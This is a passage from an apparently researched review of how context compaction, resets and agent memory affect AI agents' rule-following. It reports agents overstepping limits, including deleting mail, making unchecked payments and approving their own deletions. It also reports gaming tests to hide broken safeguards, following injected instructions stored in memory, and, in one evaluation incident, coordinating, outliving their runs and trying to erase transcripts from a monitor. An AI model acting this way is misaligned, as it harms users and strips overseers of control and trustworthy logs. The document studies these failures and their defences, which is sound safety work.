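In Chen's experiment, the agent made a single decision. Ying and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested agents on tasks with several steps in 16 areas of work, including refunds, cloud services and email. The forbidden action became available only after the agent had done some of the permitted work, and the agent always had a safe way to finish. The researchers counted a failure only if the agent changed something it had no authority to change.

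The researchers deliberately left the rule out of the summaries, so the study shows how agents behave after losing a rule, but not how often real summaries omit one.

In six of the areas, agents crossed the boundary in 55% of runs when the summary omitted the rules and the forbidden action was available. With the rules intact, the rate was 9.3%. Urgency, such as an approaching deadline, had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% among runs with the rules missing and the action available.

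In ten further areas, the violation rate was 62% without the rules and zero with them, over 250 runs each. Ying and colleagues then tested in four of these areas whether summarizing was harmful in itself. Agents committed no violations in 100 runs with the full context or in 100 runs with a summary that kept the rules, but the rate was 87% with a summary that omitted them. The four areas were among those with the highest rates, so 62% is a better estimate of the effect across different kinds of work. The two zeros are more informative than the 87%, because they show that these agents could work safely from a summary that kept the rules.

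Models differed widely in what they did without the rules. Over the ten areas, Tencent's hy4-preview crossed the boundary in 30% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 92%. In one task, the operator asked the agent for a recommendation about abusive accounts and told it not to suspend any. After the summary dropped that rule, hy4-preview still asked the policy lead for approval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash suspended five accounts. A habit of asking before drastic actions gives some protection when a summary drops a rule, though an agent that asks too often is of little use.

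### A test with an inbox

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that combined real summaries with a long task and closely resembled the email agent's situation. They based it on a February 2026 incident in which an OpenClaw agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction.

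In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens and then sent a neutral message such as "Keep going." The researchers made 20 summaries and ran five continuations from each. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards.

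The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those 30 cases. The violation rate was 37% in the 75 continuations that started from a summary without the instruction, and 8% in the 25 that started from a summary with it. The first figure is close to Chen's 38%, although the tasks were very different. But the 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries, and no comparison group kept working past 100,000 tokens without compaction.

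When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, violations fell from 30 to 13. One agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### Constraint pinning

If violations happen because summaries lose rules, the harness can keep the rules out of the summarizer's hands. Chen calls this constraint pinning. The harness copies each rule into a separate store, leaves that store out of compaction and inserts the rules word for word into every new context. It also checks that the new context still contains them. In the notation used earlier, a reset becomes

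c → s + q + C(c) + r + m

where r now stands for the pinned rules. The summary C(c) can be as short as the developer likes, because no rule depends on it.

Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models in Chen's main experiment. It added about 47 tokens at each compaction, which is less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It didn't make agents refuse permitted work. Chen tested actions close to the forbidden ones, such as emailing a colleague or spending less than the limit, and agents with pinned rules completed 99% of them, compared with 90% for agents with the rule in an ordinary, uncompacted history.

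Agents still broke pinned rules in 17% of runs when Chen added a forged message to the recent context that claimed to come from the operator and to replace those rules. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from the conversation lowered this to 10%, a difference of about four runs in 60. Both the real rule and the forged update reach the model as text, and it has no reliable way to tell which one has authority. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules from outside the context. The email agent's harness, for example, could accept rule changes only from the manager's account, which would stop the supplier but not an intruder who had taken over that account.

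The harness must also find the rules before it can pin them. Chen's method can't protect unstated expectations because it needs a rule that someone can quote. For stated rules, Wang and colleagues use a small model to list each lasting instruction as the user gives it, much as Shen and colleagues' system does, and the harness attaches the list to every summary. This method kept between 90% and 95% of the rules in their three kinds of session, including the long chats where a better prompt had kept less than 40%. Rules about which actions an agent may take were the hardest to catch, at 88%.

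The small model takes rules only from the user's messages, so a supplier's email could not add one. But the procedure Wang and colleagues describe never removes rules. If the manager said on Friday that the agent could now delete the newsletters, Wednesday's ban would still be on the list, and the agent would have to work out which instruction applied.

### SafeContext and damaged rules

A summary can also keep a rule in a form that no longer works. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three failures. In eviction, the rule disappears. In aliasing, it becomes weaker, as when "delete nothing until a person has checked it" becomes "be careful with deletions". In binding instability, the wording remains but applies to the wrong thing, so a rule about all mail might seem to cover only invoices. A harness that searched the summary for the word "delete" would detect only eviction.

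Santos-Grueiro's system, SafeContext, resembles constraint pinning. It identifies rules before shortening the history and reserves part of the context for them. When space is tight, it repeats them briefly near the final request. It also checks whether each rule still applies to the right person, action and object.

Santos-Grueiro's results were much weaker than Chen's. Santos-Grueiro tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave them a context of only 260 tokens, which had to hold the rules, tool results and the request. Pinning with reminders raised the share of answers that respected every rule from about 2.7% to 6.1% compared with cutting off old text. It made no difference on average compared with a well-structured summary.

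The small models and tiny context probably explain much of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the three models, and in Shen and colleagues' experiment with reminders, it broke the rule in 17.5% of long-history runs even when the user had just repeated the rule. Pinning can help only if the model follows the rules it sees. It also makes sense that pinning did not improve on structured summaries, since it adds little when a summary already keeps the rules.

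A revised version of the paper reports 90 runs with larger models in which no model proposed a forbidden action, even though shortening the history removed or damaged the rule in 20 of them. The tool descriptions hinted indirectly at the policy, which may have been enough to prevent violations. A developer could state in the delete tool's description that deletions need approval, since the harness sends that description to the model on every call.

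The revised version also covers what a harness should do when the rules don't fit in the space reserved for them. In 48 constructed cases, a harness that inserted as many of the relevant rules as it could proceeded with an incomplete set in 25. A harness that first checked whether the rules fit stopped in all 25 of those cases. Santos-Grueiro recommends stopping, because an observer can't tell an agent with half its rules from one with all of them. The email agent is unlikely to reach this limit, since a dozen rules of 47 tokens each total only 564 tokens.

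## Memory that survives a reset

A reset reloads the agent's persistent memory, so anything the agent wrote there can keep influencing it. Suppose on Tuesday the email agent asks whether to delete a batch of old newsletters, and the manager replies, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent deletes them and saves a note that the manager doesn't want to be asked for confirmation. That night the harness clears the context. On Wednesday the agent starts with its instructions, its task and the note, but without the conversation about newsletters. If someone then asks it to change the firm's payment details, the note gives it a reason not to check with the manager.

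In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make this mistake with notes they have written themselves. The users in the experiments make ordinary requests, and nobody attacks the agent. Its notes cause harm later because it applies them too widely.

### From a small chore to a large payment

In the main experiment, an agent first did one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. It had a tool for saving notes and a reminder to keep a note about the user. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user pushed back in one of six ways, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". Each model went through all 120 combinations of chore and reply.

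The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session and gave the agent a simulated task. A language model rated the stakes of these tasks at a median of 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 scenarios, half about coding and half about everyday matters such as housing and immigration, the agent could find a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, it could discover a problem by running an optional check, without involving the user. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the agent went ahead without asking or checking.

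Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of scenario. In one task, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 applied it unchecked in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without memory.

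The agent's system message in these sessions included instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted. A general rule like this survives every reset, but here it did not outweigh a specific note about what the user wanted.

Some of the users' replies were ambiguous, and a person might reasonably take "you don't need to keep asking me" as a lasting preference. But no user told the agent to skip checks it could run by itself, and the notes led it to skip those too. The effect was similar when the user said "you should prioritize speed here" instead of waiving confirmation. Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the request to that task, and with these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 13% to 28%.

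### Overgeneralizing when writing and when reading

Liang and colleagues explain the failure in terms of scope, the set of situations in which a preference or procedure applies. An agent overgeneralizes when writing a note if the note's stated scope covers situations outside the scope that the original conversation justifies. It overgeneralizes when reading the note if it acts on it in a situation that neither scope covers.

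For the email agent, a full note would pair the permission with its condition, while a shortened one would keep only the permission:

m(full) = (act without asking, old newsletters)

m(short) = (act without asking, anything)

Suppose acting without asking is safe for old newsletters and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows the full note exactly does no harm, but if it follows the short note exactly, its rate of harmful actions equals the share of its decisions that are not about old newsletters.

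The agents wrote many notes like the short one. Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the original instructions on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. After one deletion, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions (e.g., deletions)".

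Better wording alone would not solve the problem. Agents with narrower notes still acted unsafely in 79% of episodes, close to the 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, yet its notes still made unsafe actions more common in every type of scenario. A reviewer who approved notes because they looked narrow would therefore let many harmful ones through.

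### Notes about feedback and repairs

Notes can also distort an agent's judgment. In a second set of experiments, some users described a painful event and asked for kindness, and others complained that gentle feedback had let their mistakes through. The agents saved notes about these conversations and later assessed each user's work in new sessions.

After notes about kindness, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22%, and preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. Notes about strictness had the opposite effect. With them, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. These are large changes for an agent that reviews contracts or invoices, and someone who checked only whether it finished the review would miss them.

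A third set tested notes about procedures. In ten sessions, the agent repaired outdated software tests and kept a note about how to do this work. Changing the tests was right in those sessions because the program was correct and the agent could not edit it. The researchers then gave the agent 50 new cases in which the test was correct and the program contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that let unknown users delete things. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the fault.

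They also ran the agents on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The table shows the share of broken safeguards that each model hid by making the test pass, and the change in its cheating rate on the benchmark.

| Model | Safeguards hidden, no memory (%) | With transcripts (%) | With own notes (%) | Change in benchmark cheating with notes (points) |
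|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 | +4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 | +16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 | +19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 | +45 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | +1 |

Opus 4.8's cheating on the benchmark rose from 29% to 74% of runs, while Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues point out that the stronger Sonnet and Opus models were affected more. But Opus 4.8 hid far fewer broken safeguards than the two Sonnet models did.

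Fable 5's result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers counted runs that reached a limit of 300 messages as not cheating. Among the runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rose from 22% to 34%, and Opus 4.8's rose from 60% to 95%. Neither way of counting is clearly right, because having a note changes which runs finish. In the safeguard test, a separate safety filter ended 39% of the sessions in which Fable 5 had notes, but Fable 5's rate was still only 8.7% after the researchers excluded those sessions.

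After just one repair session, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 hid more than half of the faults. Opus 4.8 hid 8% after five sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each of these figures comes from only six notes, so one or two unusually harmful notes could account for much of the variation.

These experiments show that an agent's own notes can cause serious failures, but not how often they do so in practice. The researchers scripted the conversations, chose later tasks where the notes should not apply, and loaded one small memory file automatically. Five of the six models came from Anthropic. Adding an unrelated user profile that made up most of the file changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most five percentage points, so the effect persisted even when the notes were less than half of the file.

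### Condensing a conversation into a note

Liang and colleagues also gave agents the raw transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. Because a transcript is the original conversation, it can't state too broad a scope, so any harm it causes comes from how the agent reads it. The table gives unsafe actions in the 200 scenarios where the agent should have asked the user, averaged over coding and everyday tasks.

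| Model | No memory (%) | Transcript (%) | Own note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

For most models, a note did much more harm than the conversation it came from. This is probably because the note turns a user's remark into advice for future sessions, without the context that the transcript preserves. Summaries that drop a prohibition and notes that drop the limits of a permission similarly leave the agent with fewer restrictions than the user gave it.

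Keeping transcripts only partly solves the problem. Opus 4.8 did as badly with transcripts as with notes. When Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either transcripts or notes. Liang and colleagues don't know why batches have this effect. A transcript also carries over everything else from the old session, including any injected text, which defeats much of the purpose of a reset.

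A developer could have the agent quote the user's words in the note, along with the task and the date. The email agent would then record that on Tuesday the manager said "no need to check with me" about old newsletters. This would keep the agent from overgeneralizing when it writes the note, but Liang and colleagues did not test this approach, and their results for narrower notes suggest that much of the problem would remain.

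### Instructions that an attacker gets into memory

The supplier's injected line can influence an agent for the rest of a session, and for much longer if the agent copies it into a note. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, measured how often agents store such an instruction and how often they act on it later. Leong tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a chain of four sessions, clearing the conversation after each session. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up company rules in a document store and save them, and the attacker had planted an instruction to send mail to an outside address. The next two sessions were unrelated. In the last, the user asked the agent to draft a status email.

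Eighteen of the 29 models sent mail to the attacker's address at least once, and seven did so in at least nine runs out of ten. A software bug provided good evidence that the stored note was responsible. In an earlier version of the experiment, the bug had discarded the text the agents tried to save. GPT-5.1 sent mail to the attacker in ten of ten runs after Leong fixed the bug, and in none after he reintroduced the bug the same day.

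Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 followed the stored instruction in one of ten runs, GPT-5.1 in all ten and GPT-5.2 in five. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the instruction. The few times Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved the attacker's address, they recorded it as part of a security warning.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, but they sent almost no mail at all because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content of the email and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku in 6. A stored instruction can therefore look harmless in testing because the agent has had no occasion to follow it.

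Results varied with what the agent had written down. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku, the agent sent mail to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding order in memory. It sent none in the other 23, where the note contained a warning, a request to verify the address, or no mention of it. This comparison can't prove that the wording caused the difference, because an agent that was suspicious from the start might do better for other reasons.

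In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of attacks, with 288 cases that could harm the user, a project's owner or an outsider. They ran two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once an instruction from outside content had entered the agent's memory, the agent followed it in a later session 59% to 76% of the time. In about 56% of these later sessions, the agent followed the instruction and also completed its assigned task, with no odd behaviour along the way.

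The influence faded slowly as the agent did other work. After four unrelated sessions, the rate had fallen from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini. Developers therefore can't rely on unrelated work to remove a bad note's influence.

Both studies made it easy for the instruction to enter memory. Leong's user told the agent to save any rules it found, and MemHarmBench's first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials, outside content did not easily get Claude Code or Codex to overwrite their memory files. The high rates therefore describe what happens once an instruction is in memory, not how often attackers get it there. The email agent would be more exposed if the manager had told it to learn the firm's procedures from the mail.

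### Refused but still stored

Gadgil and colleagues started from files that already contained a malicious instruction, as might happen if a user copied a configuration from an online forum. They gave the agent an ordinary task, then an unrelated one, then another ordinary task, each in a new session. The table shows the results for an instruction that would expose a private key. Each figure comes from ten trials.

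| Model | Obeyed in first session (%) | Obeyed in last session (%) | Instruction still stored at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Opus 4.7 never obeyed or removed the instruction, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted it and wrote a security rule in its place. Opus did warn the user about a different planted instruction, to promote a credit card, and offered to delete the lines. Asking before deleting is reasonable, because an agent that freely edits its own instructions might delete a rule the manager wanted.

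A reset keeps the instruction but erases Opus's conclusion that it was malicious, because that conclusion exists only in the session's context. The next session has to reach the conclusion again, and a different model may not. Haiku obeyed the same instruction in most trials, and Gadgil and colleagues note that a user running low on their usage allowance may switch to a weaker model.

A harness could fix this by recording each refusal. When the agent reports a suspicious note, the harness would move the note to a separate store that no session loads and ask the manager what to do with it. The agent would not need permission to delete anything, and it would not read the instruction again the next morning.

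Agents sometimes made an attack harder to remove without recognizing it. GPT-5.2 rarely carried out an instruction to install software with known security flaws, but in one case it copied the instruction into the main instruction file, which Codex loads at the start of every session. The copy would have remained even if the user had found and deleted the original.

### Files, shared workspaces and other agents

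Haiku rose from 60% to 100% because it wrote the harmful code into a project file in the first session, then found that file in the last session and treated the code as normal for the project. Emptying the memory file after the first session would have removed the instruction but left the harmful code in the project file. In general, anything an agent can write to and later read works as memory, whether or not the developer intended it to.

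The same is true of anything that several agents can write to. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many installed software from a shared repository, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

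Agents that started later began with fresh contexts, but they quickly got the others' plans from the board. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent found the board and received a file of research from the agent that had founded it. The new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents also set up programs that would report to the board after their own runs had ended. An agent could therefore still influence others after it had stopped running.

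METR notes that resetting an agent's container, the closed environment it runs in, would return the agent's memory to an earlier state but leave its messages on the shared message board. The agent could read them again, along with the replies to them, so a developer has to clear or close the board as well.

Some of the agents tried to trigger a reset to erase recent activity from their transcripts, which they expected a scorer to read. METR found no evidence that they succeeded during the period it studied, but the attempts show why a monitor's log must be kept where neither the agent nor a reset can alter it.

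This is a single incident, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR didn't test whether more frequent resets would have helped. For the email agent, the equivalent channels are the mailbox, shared folders, calendar entries and any notes that other agents in the firm can edit.

### Blocking recall

Turning persistent memory off is the most thorough remedy for the harm that notes cause. It would reduce that harm to the baseline rates in Liang and colleagues' experiments. For Sonnet 4.6, that means unsafe actions in under 1% of episodes instead of around 80%. The agent would also lose every useful note.

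Leong tested a milder version and five other defences on nine open-weight models that reliably stored the planted instruction. The table gives attack success for the seven models whose results he could reproduce.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6 |
| Filtering the user's messages (two methods) | 100 |
| Filtering retrieved documents with a small model or classifier (two methods) | 100 |
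| Adding security rules to the system prompt | 100 |
| Removing the tool that reads stored notes | 0 |

Filters on the user's messages missed the instruction because it arrived in a document. Filters on documents scanned it but were too weak to detect it. When Leong gave the same document to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on harmless documents. He did not test the models as part of a working agent, and every trial used the same attack document, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect attacks with different wording.

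Removing the tool for reading notes worked in this test, but some other models searched the document store, found the attacker's original document and followed it directly. In Leong's further tests on three such models, between 32.5% and 97.5% of attacks still succeeded. GPT-5.1 followed the attacker's document in 75% of runs when it could not read its notes, and in none when Leong also removed its access to the documents. If the email agent loses its note about the supplier but can still open the supplier's message, it may write the same note again.

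### Deletion and expiry

*Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, from the research institute RAND, advises developers to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory once a system no longer needs it. The aim is to prevent the reuse of dangerous queries, the exposure of private data and the use of tool results from earlier sessions. The guidance does not set a time limit or report any tests. Encryption keeps a thief from reading stored notes, but it doesn't stop the harness from decrypting and loading a harmful one.

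Deletion works only if it removes every copy, and an ordinary product can hold many. According to OpenAI's help pages, deleting a ChatGPT chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a piece of information, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, and also check the memory summary, other chats, saved files and connected apps.

The copies also last for different lengths of time. OpenAI erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions, according to *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* states that saved memories remain until users delete them, even if they turn the feature off. A saved memory can therefore outlast the chat it came from indefinitely. After a user deletes a memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. A separately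 saved file also survives the deletion of the chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

Some settings come closer to a clean start. A temporary chat does not create or update memories, but it can still use existing ones unless the user chooses the unpersonalized version, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*. The effect of turning memory off depends on who does it. On business accounts, a workspace owner who turns it off for everyone also deletes the members' saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ Business version*.

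Expiry deletes notes automatically, so nobody has to notice that a note is harmful. It also limits how many sessions a note can affect, which keeps a small risk per session from adding up. But expiry can't prevent harm in the first few sessions, and Liang and colleagues found large effects in the session right after a note was written.

When a note is copied or reworded, it should also keep the date of the oldest material in it. Otherwise, if the email agent rewrites its notes each Friday and the harness dates them from the rewrite, an old instruction can stay in memory forever. None of these studies tested expiry, so the right period is a matter of judgment. Permissions could reasonably expire within a day, and a supplier's postal address after a year.

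### Recording who wrote a note

A harness can store the source of each note, such as the manager, a supplier's email or the agent's own conclusion. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the harness can then find and delete every note that came from them. It can also treat notes differently depending on their source. Gadgil and colleagues suggest separate levels of trust, so that a low-trust file can supply facts but can't override safety rules.

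Just showing the model the source of a note may not help. In one of Leong's tests, the harness prefixed each recalled note with a label saying that nobody had validated it. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.1 each still sent mail to the attacker in all 50 runs. Telling the agent more directly that memory was untrusted, and to send mail only to addresses the user had just given, stopped GPT-5.1 completely but had no effect on GPT-4.1 mini.

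Enforcing the distinction in code is more reliable. Leong tried a filter that removed forwarding orders from recalled notes, along with any email address the user had not mentioned in the current message. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero for all three models on which he could interpret the result. He warns that an attacker could disguise an address to get past the filter. The filter also covers only notes, so a model could still find the address in the original document.

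Recording the source of each note does little to fix the overbroad notes in *The Memory Trap*. The manager really did say "no need to check with me", so a correct record would mark the email agent's note as coming from its most trusted source, and the agent could still apply it to situations it wasn't meant to cover.

### Limiting scope and reviewing notes

Liang and colleagues propose that a harness store each note with its scope and ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. They tested neither measure. MemHarmBench gives some idea of how well a written scope works by itself. Agents followed a planted rule 15 to 20 percentage points less often when the researchers changed it so that its stated scope conflicted with the record the agent was working on. But when the rule had entered memory, agents still followed it more than 60% of the time.

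The harness, rather than the model, should therefore enforce each note's scope. It could load the note about newsletters only when the agent is deleting newsletters, so the note isn't in the context when a payment request arrives. The harness would have to classify tasks correctly, and it will sometimes withhold a useful note. For payments and other irreversible actions, it could require the manager's approval whatever the notes contain. If a note were then applied outside its scope, the manager could reject the payment in a few seconds and avoid losing a large sum of money.

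Gadgil and colleagues recommend that a person explicitly approve changes to important memory files, though they did not test any defences. This review would probably catch an instruction to send invoices to a stranger, but it would be less useful against a note such as "the manager prefers quick action", which is accurate and looks harmless. People also tire of approving notes, and a manager who has told the agent to stop asking questions is unlikely to read them carefully.

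Liang and colleagues recommend judging notes by both their text and how agents behave when given them. Before the email agent's note becomes permanent, the harness could run a few simulated tasks with and without it, including changing a supplier's bank details and deleting a contract. If the agent asks for approval when it doesn't have the note but acts without asking when it does, the harness should reject the note or restrict it to newsletters.

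## What limits and resets cost in capability and consistency

A full reset on Tuesday night removes the supplier's injected line from the email agent's context, along with all the useful information from that day. The agent may have learned that a customer writes from two addresses, or promised somebody a refund by Friday. A summary can keep some of this, but the model writing it has to predict what the agent will need later.

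### When two histories produce the same summary

Suppose a supplier asks on Friday for payment of a disputed invoice, and the agent's only record of it is the line "supplier invoices dealt with" in Wednesday's summary. The summary would contain the same line whether the firm had paid the invoice by cheque or left it unpaid, so the agent can't tell whether the firm still owes the money.

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, put the argument in general terms. Compaction C loses information, so there can be two different histories, H₁ and H₂, for which

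C(H₁) = C(H₂)

When a context limit or reset removes the only difference between two histories, the model receives the same input after either one and gives each possible answer with the same probability. If a later question has a different right answer in the two cases, the model will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A more capable model would face the same problem, because the fact it needs isn't in its input.

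The safety case for resets also depends on different histories leading to the same new context. An injected line loses its effect only if the new context is the same as it would have been without that line. The harness should make some histories indistinguishable while keeping others distinct, but a short summary can't keep many of them distinct.

### How long a summary has to be

Tirmazi and colleagues worked out how long a summary must be to answer a given set of questions. For example, suppose the firm has ten suppliers and has paid four of them. There are 210 ways to choose four suppliers out of ten. A summary with room for only seven yes/no marks (seven bits) can take 128 forms, so at least two of the 210 possibilities must share a summary. If one includes supplier D and the other doesn't, the agent can't reliably answer "Have we paid D?" Eight bits would be enough, since they allow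 256 forms.

Their main theorem connects this kind of counting to communication complexity, an established branch of computer science. In the setup, Alice plays the summarizer, who sees the whole history and sends one message to Bob, the model that reads the summary. Bob must then answer a question from that message alone, and Alice didn't know the question in advance. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do equally well. Known limits on the length of Alice's message therefore apply to compaction too.

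Their own example is an agent that has listed the outside software packages a program uses. After compaction, a user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the program uses any of them. The user's list might contain just one package, and it could be any package, so the summary has to identify the program's whole list exactly. For N packages out of U possible ones, that takes at least

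N × log₂(U/N) bits

Writing out a list of 300 packages, each identified by a 32-bit number, takes 9,600 bits. The minimum is about 7,100 bits, so compaction can save very little here.

An approximate record doesn't help much either. If it gives a false match for 1% of the packages the program doesn't use, and the user's list has 200 such packages, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

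Still, 7,100 bits is less than a kilobyte, which would fit in most summaries. In practice, though, a long history contains a great many such lists, and the summary has to be written before it's clear which one the user will ask about. The theorem also covers only what the agent can answer from the summary, so an agent that can reopen the program's files can make the list again.

Tirmazi and colleagues then tested a working product, Anthropic's compaction service, under favourable conditions. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had the service summarize them. They explained in the prompt that the only later questions would be whether a given address had been on the list. In three runs of 200 questions, the model was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it was wrong 2% of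 the time.

The summaries were under two kilobytes and described the list in general terms, for example as containing many fake PayPal pages. A Bloom filter (a standard data structure) of the same size would have been wrong about a third of the time. Few agents need to memorize 15,000 addresses, and it would make more sense to save them to a file. But the result shows that a model can keep the gist of a long record and lose nearly all of its individual entries, even when the questions are known in advance.

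### Why benchmark scores barely change

Salle and colleagues tested whether these losses make agents noticeably worse at long tasks when compaction is frequent. They used three difficult benchmarks, in which agents had to reproduce the code behind machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuild a program without seeing its source code (ProgramBench) or train a small language model (PostTrainBench). The researchers kept the harness the same and varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models averaged about 15 and 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, and no more than two at the highest.

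The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench score stayed about the same across thresholds. The PostTrainBench results were too variable to support a conclusion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted.

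The choice of method affected some models' performance. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus 4.6's did not clearly change. Saving the complete history to a file that the agent could open later did not improve performance, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it.

These scores came from a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs for each task and setting, which could be too few to detect a modest effect. They also exclude runs that failed to produce a valid result. But Salle and colleagues argue that the scores stayed flat mainly because the benchmarks are "compaction-friendly". The goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work stays on disk, so after a summary the agent can read its files to see how far it has got.

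The files don't record how the agent was supposed to work. The ProgramBench scores held steady while the summaries dropped about one of the task's three rules at the first compaction and two by the tenth. An agent that copied the program from the internet would get full marks on a test suite that checks only whether the finished program works.

The researchers rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the task average regardless of the number of compactions. The adjusted score was 0.03 below the average with no compactions, 0.14 below with four to seven, and 0.28 below with 32 or more. However, runs with more compactions were also longer, which gave agents more time to cheat, and the researchers could not show statistically that losing a rule led to breaking it.

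The difference between goals and working rules also appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which people had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. With a second judging model, the measured overall loss was 24.5%, and the pattern was similar.

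The email agent is in a worse position than a coding agent on a benchmark, because the manager keeps adding instructions during the week.

### Tasks with and without the history

Chai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, questions whose answers do lie in a long record of earlier work. In LongMemEval-S, the record is about 115,000 tokens of past conversations with a user. In AgentLongBench, it is a simulated agent's run, here up to 256,000 tokens long. Every condition except full history limited the model's context to 32,000 tokens. The table also shows how long the model took to prepare to answer, including any time spent writing a summary.

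| What the model could use | LongMemEval-S, correct (%) | Wait (seconds) | AgentLongBench, tasks completed (%) | Wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 86.6 | 0.30 | 59.5 | 0.17 |
| Most recent text only | 26.8 | 0.19 | 25.4 | 0.11 |
| Summary only | 45.6 | 18.92 | 15.8 | 97.04 |
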